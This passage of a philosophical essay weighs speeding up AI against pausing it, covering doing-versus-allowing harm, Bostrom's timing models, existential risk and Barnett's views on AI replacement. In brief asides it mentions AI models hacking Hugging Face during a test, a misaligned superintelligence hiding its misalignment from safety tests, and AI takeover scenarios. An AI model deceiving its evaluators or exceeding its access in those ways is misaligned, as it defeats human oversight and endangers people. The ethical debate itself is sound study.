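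Woollard offers a fuller answer. In both of her examples, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital immediately. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could block it with his car, but he would then reach the hospital too late, so he drives on. In the second, the boulder blocks Bob's road, and he pushes it down a slope, where it kills Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder.

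When Bob pushes the boulder, he imposes on Victor by intruding on Victor's body, which belongs to Victor. A duty to block the boulder would impose on Bob, because it would put his car, and in this case his life, at Victor's service. Woollard argues that nothing really belongs to us unless we are protected against both kinds of intrusion. Other people must not damage it without our consent, and we must usually be free not to use it for their benefit. This gives her a reply to Howard-Snyder, because doing harm is an intrusion and allowing harm is not, whereas the difference between the upper and lower body has nothing to do with intrusion.

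A patient who will die without a cure is in much the same position as Bob. The patient may not push a boulder at someone else to get treatment, however badly he needs it, and it's hard to see why a developer could do so for him. The victims of a runaway AI system would be like Victor at the bottom of the slope, since they would have been safe from it if nobody had built it. A consequentialist can still reply that people's bodies don't belong to them in so strong a sense. Woollard also accepts that other considerations can sometimes override people's authority over what belongs to them, so her argument doesn't rule out every risk taken for the sake of a benefit.

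Kamm looks instead at what the victim loses. When we let someone die, he loses only life that he would have had through our help, and saving him would have interfered with us. But if we kill a man by pushing him into the water, he loses years that he would have had anyway. Kamm thinks people have a stronger claim against us to what they have without our help. Similarly, a patient who dies before AI produces a cure loses years that the developers' work would have given him, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would lose years that they could have had without AI.

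Kamm's and Woollard's arguments apply better to a firm than to a government. If Anthropic holds back its own model, it declines to use its own resources, and the patient loses only what Anthropic's help would have given him. A legislature that bans the model withholds other people's help, and the patient would have had the extra years of life without any help from the legislature. The two arguments therefore make a good case against deploying a dangerous system, but a weaker one for saying that a legal ban merely lets patients die.

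### A patient who wants AI slowed

Emma Pierson, an AI professor, has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people. She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. One in four women with the mutation develop breast cancer by age 40, and her mother developed it at 45. In June 2026, when she was 35 and surgeons had just removed her ovaries, she published an essay in The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She wrote that she was rooting for delays and hoping that OpenAI's GPT-6, then unreleased, would disappoint.

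Amodei, who was Pierson's mentor when she entered the field, suggested in 2024 that AI might reduce deaths from cancer by 95%. Pierson doubts that a cure is close. AI does best where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Data on cancer come from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which take time, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She also thinks scientists have not yet made full use of the AI they already have.

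Pierson is certain that AI will contribute to a cure for cancer, and says she would cheer for more powerful systems if that were all they did. She wants them delayed because of their other effects, which she thinks institutions are not ready to handle. Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. The company feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology, which made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely.

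Pierson's argument doesn't rely on the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm. She doesn't claim that deaths from cancer matter less because nobody caused them, and a consequentialist who rejects Foot's and Quinn's arguments could agree with her.

Andreessen's argument about unseen losses suggests a response to Pierson. She can accept a greater risk of cancer for herself, but not for other women with the same mutation. If faster AI would have saved them, their deaths count against a delay even if nobody notices them. That is fair, but accelerationists can't accept the risk of a catastrophe for other people either. Someone who believes in the asymmetry could say that imposing that risk is harder to justify than delaying a cure. To answer the objection, Pierson has to show that slower AI would delay a cure only a little and that rushing AI would do more damage than the wait.

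## The view that the life expectancy of living people should decide

Whether Pierson is right depends on how long patients would have to wait and how much safer the wait would make everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses a series of models to work out when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive, if they care only about living long and well.

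Bostrom begins by rejecting the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but nobody alive today is safe from ageing and disease, and 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

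He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient may die during the operation, but if it succeeds, he gains many healthy years. If he refuses it, his risk of dying on any given day is small, but the risk accumulates and he can expect to live only a few more months. He might do better still by waiting for a more skilful surgeon, if he survives the wait.

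Bostrom's comparison to a surgery patient suits some people better than others. The patient has months to live, while the average person in his models has 40 years. Most people can therefore wait for the better surgeon at much less risk than the patient.

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for this paper, so he counts only how existing people fare. He leaves out future generations, which he included in 2003 when he argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He also gives no weight to who or what causes a death, so a death from AI and a death from a heart attack both count as the loss of the years the person would have had. Barnett takes a similar approach but compares numbers of deaths instead of years of life.

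### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive would live another 40 years on average, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with it, medicine could give everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. If that risk stayed constant, people would live about 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

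Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Since 40 is about 3% of 1,400, x can be as high as 97%.

The general rule uses the mortality hazard, which is a person's chance per year of dying of ordinary causes. Someone with a constant hazard m can expect to live another 1/m years. Bostrom writes m₀ for the hazard before superintelligence and m₁ for the hazard after a successful launch, and gives life before and after a quality of q₀ and q₁. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which means that

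x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the limit rises from 97% to 98.6%.

These limits are so high mainly because they assume that superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the limit at 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people now alive could expect to live another 60. On these terms, curing cancer and heart disease might justify a large risk, but only stopping ageing could justify one close to 97%. Bostrom has since said that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

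The rule assumes that both qualities are positive, so it does not cover a future in which people survive but would be better off dead. Bostrom points out that a misaligned system might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable probability of building one could be even higher than 97%. That conclusion follows only if the survivors have lives worth living.

Few advocates of a pause want AI development to stop for ever, though. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. For most people in this debate, the useful comparison is between launching superintelligence now and launching it later.

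### How long to wait

In the second model, safety research reduces a launch's catastrophe risk p at a proportional rate r, while people continue to die at the rate m₀.

Waiting one more year does two good things for the average person. It lowers the catastrophe risk by about r × p, which is worth 1,400 × r × p expected years, and it gives them a year of ordinary life. But a fraction m₀ of people die during that year, and each of them would have had a probability of 1 − p of getting 1,400 years. The best time to launch is when the gains from waiting have fallen to the level of the losses:

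1,400 × r × p + 1 = 1,400 × m₀ × (1 − p)

Dividing by 1,400 is the same as multiplying by m₁, so this becomes a simple stopping rule:

r × p = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Bostrom reaches the equivalent result in an appendix by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date t, with p₀ as the risk at the start:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch, and the second is the years they can expect to live after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping rule. Solving it for p shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

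Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, which makes r about 0.22. With Bostrom's hazard of 1/40, it is best to launch when the risk reaches 9.8%, after about three years and two months. In the first year, waiting cuts the risk by four percentage points, from 20% to 16%, while ordinary deaths during that year are equivalent to only about two points of risk. By the end of the delay, the risk is falling only just fast enough to offset those deaths.

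In this model, the starting risk affects how long people should wait before launch, but not how much risk they should accept when they launch. If the risk started at 50% and fell at the same rate, they would wait a little over seven years and then launch with the same 9.8% chance of killing everyone.

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because many people would die during a delay that barely reduced the risk. The published delay of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year is wrong, since Bostrom's formula gives about 31 years.

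### Whether people die that fast

The three-year delay depends on an annual hazard of 1/40, which is much too high for the next few years. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than a third as many.

The true death rate is therefore about 0.76% a year. At that rate, people following the same stopping rule would wait about eight and a half years and launch when the risk had fallen to 3%.

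This longer figure isn't quite right either, because it assumes that the death rate among people now alive will stay at 0.76%. If it did, they would live for another 130 years on average. The rate is low today because so many people are young, and it will rise as they age. Bostrom's hazard of 1/40 gets the average remaining lifespan right, but it spreads the deaths evenly over time, which moves some deaths from the 2060s to the 2020s.

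The best delay is between three and eight and a half years, and probably closer to eight and a half. The stopping rule depends on the death rate at the time of the decision, not on the average rate over people's whole lives. Even if the rate among people now alive had risen by a third by then, to 1%, the rule would still give a delay of about seven years.

None of the paper's appendices models ageing. One lets the death rate change once, when someone first has a system that could be launched, but every other calculation keeps it constant until the launch. The death rate can greatly affect the best delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months, but with a death rate of 1% it would be between eight and nine years.

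The more realistic death rate also brings the result of Bostrom's model close to that of the earlier calculation using Barnett's method, in which a year of delay had to remove 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk to break even. At today's death rate, Bostrom's rule favours waiting another year if doing so removes at least about two-thirds of a point. At a death rate of 1/40, the year would have to remove more than two points.

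### Caring less about distant years

The basic model treats a year of life in the 32nd century as equal to a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom adds a discount rate, usually 3% a year. The rate reflects only a preference for having good things sooner, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying before they arrive.

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the choice between launching now and never launching from 97% to about 44%. Even a life expectancy of a billion years would be worth only slightly more than 33 years, so the exact length of life after superintelligence hardly matters.

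If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to hurry. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting the future also favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

Bostrom then allows for diminishing returns. Ten more years probably matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. To model this, he raises the number of (discounted, quality-adjusted) years to the power of 0.74, a value he takes from health economics research.

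That is still a bold attitude to risk. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in order to double their remaining lifespan. If most people are more cautious than this, the best delays are longer than those Bostrom calculates.

The table shows how the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* changes as Bostrom adds these considerations one at a time.

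| Starting risk and how fast it falls | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50%, by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, by 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, by 1% a year | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

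The additions make little difference when safety research is fast, but when it is slow and the starting risk is high, the best delay can range from 14 to 76 years. Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world.

### Moving fast and then pausing

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks neither assumption is realistic. Before a sufficiently capable system exists, researchers have to study its weaker predecessors and guess which methods will still work. Once it exists, they can examine it directly and use it to help with the research.

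Bostrom therefore expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after the system is ready, followed by about a year of still-fast progress. Progress then slows for several years as researchers use up the easier ideas, and eventually becomes very slow. If this is right, a month of waiting adds much more safety just after the system is ready than it does before or long after. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years.

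It can even make sense to speed up the earlier work so that this productive stage comes sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice assumes that a powerful system does little damage before its makers deploy it. But the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test. The advice also assumes that a developer will stop just when its system has become most valuable and competitors are close behind. Bostrom accepts that nobody can simply choose the launch date, and that any lead the front-runner now has is a few months.

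He also models safety tests. At the start, the developers consider it equally likely that their system's risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which gives an average of 50%. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Leaving aside the improvements made in the meantime, a single pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20% and a single failure raises it to about 80%.

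Testing is valuable in Bostrom's model because it lets developers launch sooner if the results are good and hold back if they are bad. They usually do best to launch within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with. But the model leaves out the possibility that a system behaves well because it knows it is being tested. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment, and he thinks present systems are already beginning to show such awareness. If he is right, a passed test should reassure developers much less than it does in the model.

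Bostrom's views on pausing also depend on who pauses. He is relatively favourable to a front-runner that uses some of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly this kind of pause, although it comes before training, when Bostrom would expect each week of delay to improve safety less.

He is warier of a government moratorium. It might last too long, or exempt the military and so shift the work towards weapons. An international ban could prevent countries from evading the moratorium, but it might become permanent, and enforcing it might require dangerous powers of surveillance and control. A pause that came too early could also make people less willing to accept one later. And if computer chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, ending it might cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability.

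These are only possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Jones's earlier model

Economists were comparing faster growth with the risk of extinction before Bostrom wrote his paper. The closest forerunner is Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises. Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total welfare and must decide how many years to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year.

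In Jones's model the danger builds up over time, rather than coming all at once at the launch as in Bostrom's models, so the decision is when to stop rather than when to start. An annual risk of 1%, for example, would amount to almost 10% over ten years and about a third over 40.

The planner's best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If extra money adds almost nothing to a rich person's welfare, it isn't worth risking everyone's life for. But if AI also lowers the ordinary death rate, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk. Earlier work by Jones and Robert Hall helps explain why. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less and less to their welfare, while extra years of life remain valuable.

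This matters for the argument about slowing AI because many of the promised benefits are economic. People who are already comfortable have much less reason to risk their lives for faster growth than for a cure for the disease that would otherwise kill them.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The patient in Bostrom's analogy will die within months unless he has the operation. He would have less reason to have it now if a new drug might keep him alive for another 20 years. Similarly, people now alive could wait longer for superintelligence if ordinary medicine, or less powerful AI, slowed ageing first.

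Bostrom agrees that this would change his results. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most people now alive could still expect to see it. If the death rate in the three-year example were only halved, the best delay would be about six years.

He also models an extreme case in which the death rate falls to one in 1,400 as soon as a capable system exists, even though nobody has launched it. At a 3% discount rate, the best pauses lengthen, but not dramatically. With a lower discount rate and a high starting risk, some become very long.

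But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, saying only that it is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. His main results therefore in effect assume no such breakthrough, which is a serious gap in a paper about what is best for people now alive. A 30-year-old has much less reason to accept a dangerous launch next year if better medicine may keep her alive until a safer one.

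Bostrom has since agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but he noted that it has been slow so far, and he still gave no probability. He also suggested that AI might speed up this progress before reaching superintelligence, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

### What the 97% figure means

Some readers have taken 97% to be the risk that Bostrom considers acceptable. He has replied that the figure is only the risk below which launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and that his later models include considerations that the first leaves out. His reply is fair, since even in the basic model, people facing a 97% risk that fell by a fifth each year would do best to wait about ten years.

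Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching at once despite a 95% risk. This happens only in the model without discounting, and only if safety research achieves nothing. With 3% discounting, the best choice in the same case is never to launch.

Bostrom writes in a footnote to the paper that the catastrophe risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when someone launches superintelligence. On that reading, the basic model gives the same value to a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find the policy monstrous, but the gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares about the future, because the policy would leave some people to carry on.

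Bostrom has answered that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that involves killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He added that the lottery would have much more unequal results, which matters to some people.

The first part of this answer brings back the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which his models leave out. It could help a government that merely declines to stop AI companies, but not a company that launches the system. If the distinction matters, the company can't justify the launch just by showing that it would raise average life expectancy.

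### Whose choice it is

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation even if his surgeon is sure it would lengthen his life. Häggström thinks the developers of superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban.

This would give people some of the control over their own lives that Quinn thought they should have, although a majority could still impose the risk on everyone else. If most people were old or ill enough to want superintelligence quickly, Häggström's majority might vote to launch it while the risk was still high.

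He doubts that they would. He thinks very few ordinary people, if asked, would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, and people's answers might change if they or their children were dying. But Bostrom's models measure only how long and how well people live, and omit any wish to avoid gambling with everyone's life or to leave the world to somebody.

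Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out. An old person who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, while the grandchild may want to hurry for the sake of the grandparent. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people who are already alive. No opposing concern cancels a wish for humanity to continue after they die.

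Häggström also objects to Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work. He calls it "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers might draw from the paper. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone.

Bostrom says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. This is a normal way to do philosophy, and he had already spent years working out what follows from the impersonal view, on which possible future lives count too. But in his conclusion he states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, which is true only if the patients' own lifespans are what matters.

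Häggström feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press "full speed ahead". Amodei has instead called for the industry to slow down.

Bostrom also defends his focus on the living by arguing that governments behave more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible people. That is probably true, since governments spend much more on current services than on the distant future. But a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. For example, a government that borrows from the next generation may still think it would be terrible if there were no next generation.

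Even modest concern for future people changes the results a great deal. In the example with a 20% risk of extinction that falls by a fifth each year, people who launch after three years can expect to live for about 1,170 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 11 years instead, and the risk at launch would fall from nearly 10% to less than 2%.

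## The view that delay matters little beside extinction

Someone who gave up a tenth of their expected years for later generations would still be putting living people first. Utilitarians want as much total wellbeing as possible. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that if possible future people count as much as living ones, a utilitarian should accept a very long delay in technological progress for a very small reduction in the risk of extinction.

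### What a year of delay loses

The paper begins with what looks like an argument for acceleration. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and Bostrom assumes that an advanced civilisation could use it to support people whose lives are worth living. On that assumption, each year of delay in reaching that stage means that fewer such lives are ever lived.

He makes his estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. With lifespans of about a century, a century's delay would mean 10²³ fewer people ever live. That comes to about 10²¹ lives a year, or more than ten trillion a second.

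Bostrom gets a much larger figure by supposing that future people could be computer simulations. He uses estimates that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that one human mind needs 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the whole region 10³⁸, so a century's delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives.

Nobody knows whether a civilisation could settle so many stars, or whether a simulated person would feel anything. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. On either estimate, a utilitarian who brought the settlement of space forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

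### Where ten million years comes from

That reasoning leaves out the possibility that nobody ever settles space. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy all intelligent life originating on Earth, or to limit its potential permanently and drastically. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically delay technology by years or decades, so a delay would take away only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate.

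Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He doesn't spell out the calculation, but it is short. Let P be the probability that a civilisation eventually settles space, T the number of years it would last if it started now, and v the value of each of those years. The expected value of the future is then P × v × T. Suppose that a delay of D years shortens that future by D years but raises P by 0.01. The delay breaks even when

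(P + 0.01) × v × (T − D) = P × v × T

which gives

D = 0.01 × T/(P + 0.01)

Since P + 0.01 is a probability and can't exceed 1, D is at least 1% of T. If T is a billion years, D is at least ten million years. A delay that raised the chance of success from 50% to 51% could then last almost 20 million years and still break even.

The value of each year, v, cancels out, so the enormous populations in the first half of the paper do not affect the ratio, and the argument does not depend on simulated people being possible. It does depend on the future being very long, each year of it counting equally and extinction being permanent. Even if the future lasted a million years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

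By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in a billion. In the earlier calculation using Barnett's method, it had to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points, 7.5 million times as much. Both calculations count everyone who dies during the delay, but they differ mainly in whether they also count people who may never be born.

Discounting the future would also change the result, though Bostrom points out that utilitarians commonly reject discounting in ethics. At the 3% a year used in his 2026 models, even an endless future is worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years, so if survival is already likely, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about four months. Even at 0.01% a year, the justified delay would fall from ten million years to about a century.

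His argument also supports delay only where delay lowers existential risk. It counts as strongly against a pause that raises the risk by one in a billion as it does for a pause that lowers it by the same amount. A pause that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

### What the same paper says about people now alive

Bostrom then asks what a utilitarian should do on the person-affecting view, which counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. He notes that any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so who is born. Different choices would therefore lead to almost entirely different people in the distant future, so the people who count are mainly those alive now.

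He estimated in 2003 that sudden extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. For someone with a person-affecting view, he considered this a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Such a person should therefore care a great deal about preventing extinction, but not to the exclusion of everything else.

The answer changes if some people now alive could live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. That would probably require technology that stops ageing, and Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of such a breakthrough in our lifetimes below 1%. The people it saved might live for billions of subjective years, so even a small chance could be worth an enormous amount to them. People now alive would lose that chance if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who cares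 only about living people therefore has to weigh these two risks, and has a strong reason to want fast progress. Bostrom described this trade-off in 2003 and quantified it in his 2026 models.

### Whether AI would leave an empty future

Barnett thinks the argument of *Astronomical Waste* works for an asteroid but not for AI. If an asteroid killed everyone, there could be no civilisation on Earth ever again. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, and could build their own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but AIs might still live the 10²³ later lives.

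MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes a prevailing approach that treats a takeover by misaligned AI, like human extinction, as leading to a future of roughly zero value. Barnett thinks utilitarians shouldn't take this for granted, since they count wellbeing equally whoever has it. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 forum post, he concludes that people who would delay AI for a long time to prevent extinction mostly care about preserving the human species. He calls this view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist. He says its holders would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to make human extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die early.

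But showing that AI lives would have some value is not enough for Barnett's argument. If an AI civilisation were half as good as the one it replaced, preventing the replacement would save half the value of the future, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of five million years. If it were 99% as good, the figure would be 100,000 years. The case for a ten-year pause fails only if the AI civilisation would be almost exactly as good as ours would have been, or better, or if the comparison is too uncertain to guide anyone. Barnett mostly argues that it is too uncertain. He finds plausible considerations on both sides and thinks that, for a utilitarian, aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral.

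One reply is that the AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would be active but contain no wellbeing. Barnett answers that consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too. These arguments make conscious AI a serious possibility, but octopuses and humans both have nervous systems, so comparing them is weak evidence about machines that don't. A 10% chance that nobody would be there to enjoy the future is enough to make a one percentage point cut in extinction risk worth a million years of delay, unless an equal chance that AIs would do better than us offsets it.

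Conscious AIs might also pursue worthless ends. Barnett quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks comparing AIs to corporations is as realistic as comparing them to children. Christiano imagines an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximise something like profit. Barnett replies that the AIs might enjoy it. He argues that a person's desire for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's desire for paperclips, and that satisfying either could make someone happy. He also expects AIs to pick up human ideas about value from the human writing in their training data. Humans, meanwhile, are not very good utilitarians. Few want to fill the universe with happy beings, and many would rather protect a wilderness than build data centres there for conscious AIs.

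In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one reader argued that most future value will come from beings who set out to create good lives, rather than from by-products of economic activity. Two civilisations might both try to do this and still differ a hundredfold in how much good they achieved. Another commenter found it "pretty wild" to expect AIs with unknown values to serve utilitarian ends better than humans, some of whom are known to be utilitarians.

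How the AIs came to power is also evidence about their values. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which AIs with a far greater capacity for wellbeing get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). AIs that cared about wellbeing could spare eight billion people with almost no effect on their other plans. If they killed everyone anyway, they probably didn't care much about wellbeing, which makes a flourishing civilisation afterwards less likely.

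Delay also keeps more options open. As the first commenter noted, people who stay in control can still choose to create AIs with better values later, which they can't do if AI has killed them. Barnett replies that a pause may only postpone an inevitable transition to a world run by AI. He thinks supporters of delay must show that it would permanently improve the future, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. He would be right if a pause merely postponed the same takeover by the same kind of AI. But supporters of a pause want developers to use the time to build AI that doesn't kill people, and human survival would change the future about as permanently as any decision could.

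Some philosophers embrace the conclusion that Barnett draws from utilitarianism. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to leave them the planet's resources. An essay in AI Frontiers accepts that utilitarianism could recommend this and treats it as a reason to keep utilitarians from steering AI companies. It recommends Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others' wellbeing in proportion to our connection with them. *Eigenism* (2026) holds that replacing people with billions of interchangeable, disconnected AI agents would not nurture the social ties that matter. The theory therefore gives people an openly non-utilitarian reason to want humanity to continue. But people living a billion years from now would also be barely connected to us, so the theory is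 a poor basis for a ten-million-year delay.

Barnett's argument is therefore strongest against people who favour a pause purely on utilitarian grounds and are confident that AIs would have lives as good as ours. Many supporters of a pause have other reasons for it and lack that confidence.

### Whether the living still count

Other critics object that Bostrom's calculation gives too little weight to the living. On his cautious estimate, delaying the settlement of space by one second prevents over a thousand times as many future lives as there are people alive today. At the current death rate, more than 600 trillion people would die from ordinary causes during a delay of ten million years, and a strict utilitarian would accept all those deaths to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett compares this to entering a catastrophic war because someone has calculated that it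 will do more good than harm over the next billion years.

Extinction would kill the living too. If a year's delay removes two percentage points of risk, it passes Barnett's own test without counting future people. Counting them changes the verdict only when a year's delay removes less than about 0.75 percentage points of risk but more than Bostrom's threshold of one in a billion.

Within that range, people can give the future some but not all of the weight. Suppose someone thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also end humanity's history and prevent all later lives. A year of delay would then be justified if it cut extinction risk by at least 0.075 percentage points. At today's death rate, this person would accept a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, which Barnett rejects, but would never accept a delay of ten million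 years.

It is harder to explain why the future should count for ten times as much as the present and not a trillion times. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom anticipates this kind of compromise. He argues that even if part of what we value, such as diversity, grows more slowly as the population grows, extra lives can still dominate as long as some significant part of the good keeps adding up with each new life. Anyone who wants to stop the future from swamping the present must therefore either deny that the value of extra lives keeps growing without limit or hold that we owe living people something that no number of possible lives can outweigh, as many people believe about their own children.

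Bostrom's conclusion doesn't rely on a distinction between doing and allowing harm. He counts a cancer patient's death in full as a loss from delay, even though the government only allowed it. He also counts some 10²¹ lives lost for each year of delay, which accelerationists rarely mention, and still favours safety. A consequentialist who agrees with Barnett that letting die is as bad as killing can therefore support a pause.

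But the same arithmetic would also justify killing. If killing a million patients, rather than leaving them without a cure, let a government cut existential risk by one in a billion, a strict utilitarian who accepted Bostrom's numbers would have to approve. Someone who accepts the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm can support the pause for the sake of future people and still refuse to kill the patients. Bostrom acknowledges that views combining utilitarian and other principles might not lead to his conclusion, depending on the other principles.

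## Whether a pause does harm or allows it

Anyone who supports a pause but would refuse to kill patients must believe that a pause doesn't kill them. Two people argued about this in an online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper. One, apparently Barnett, wrote that if he had cancer and somebody stopped the cure from arriving in time, that person would have harmed him, even if they called it a forgone benefit.

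His critic pointed out that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure, or a government agency that turns down her grant application. Barnett replied that the scientist and the agency decline to help, whereas a legal pause stops people who are trying to help. He compared the pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies.

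The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but did not agree that the use of force explains why. A surgeon who abandons an operation halfway through also harms the patient, without forcing anyone to do anything. Someone who forces a scientist to retire wrongs her, but doesn't seem to wrong everyone her later discoveries might have saved.

Lawsuits are a poor test of who has done harm. As Barnett said, he couldn't sue legislators whose pause led to billions of deaths, but the deaths would matter just as much. The critic then conceded that a patient who dies has suffered a harm, but made the narrower claim that the disease is responsible for it, not the regulator. On this view, saying that regulation would "cause grave harm" is unfair because it holds regulators to the stricter standard for doing harm. The critic did not object to calling the deaths a cost.

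Barnett is right that stopping a rescuer is different from declining to be one, but force doesn't settle who does harm, as the critic says. Philosophers have tried to find out what does by comparing cases in which someone takes away something that would have saved a life.

### A net, a respirator and a phone call

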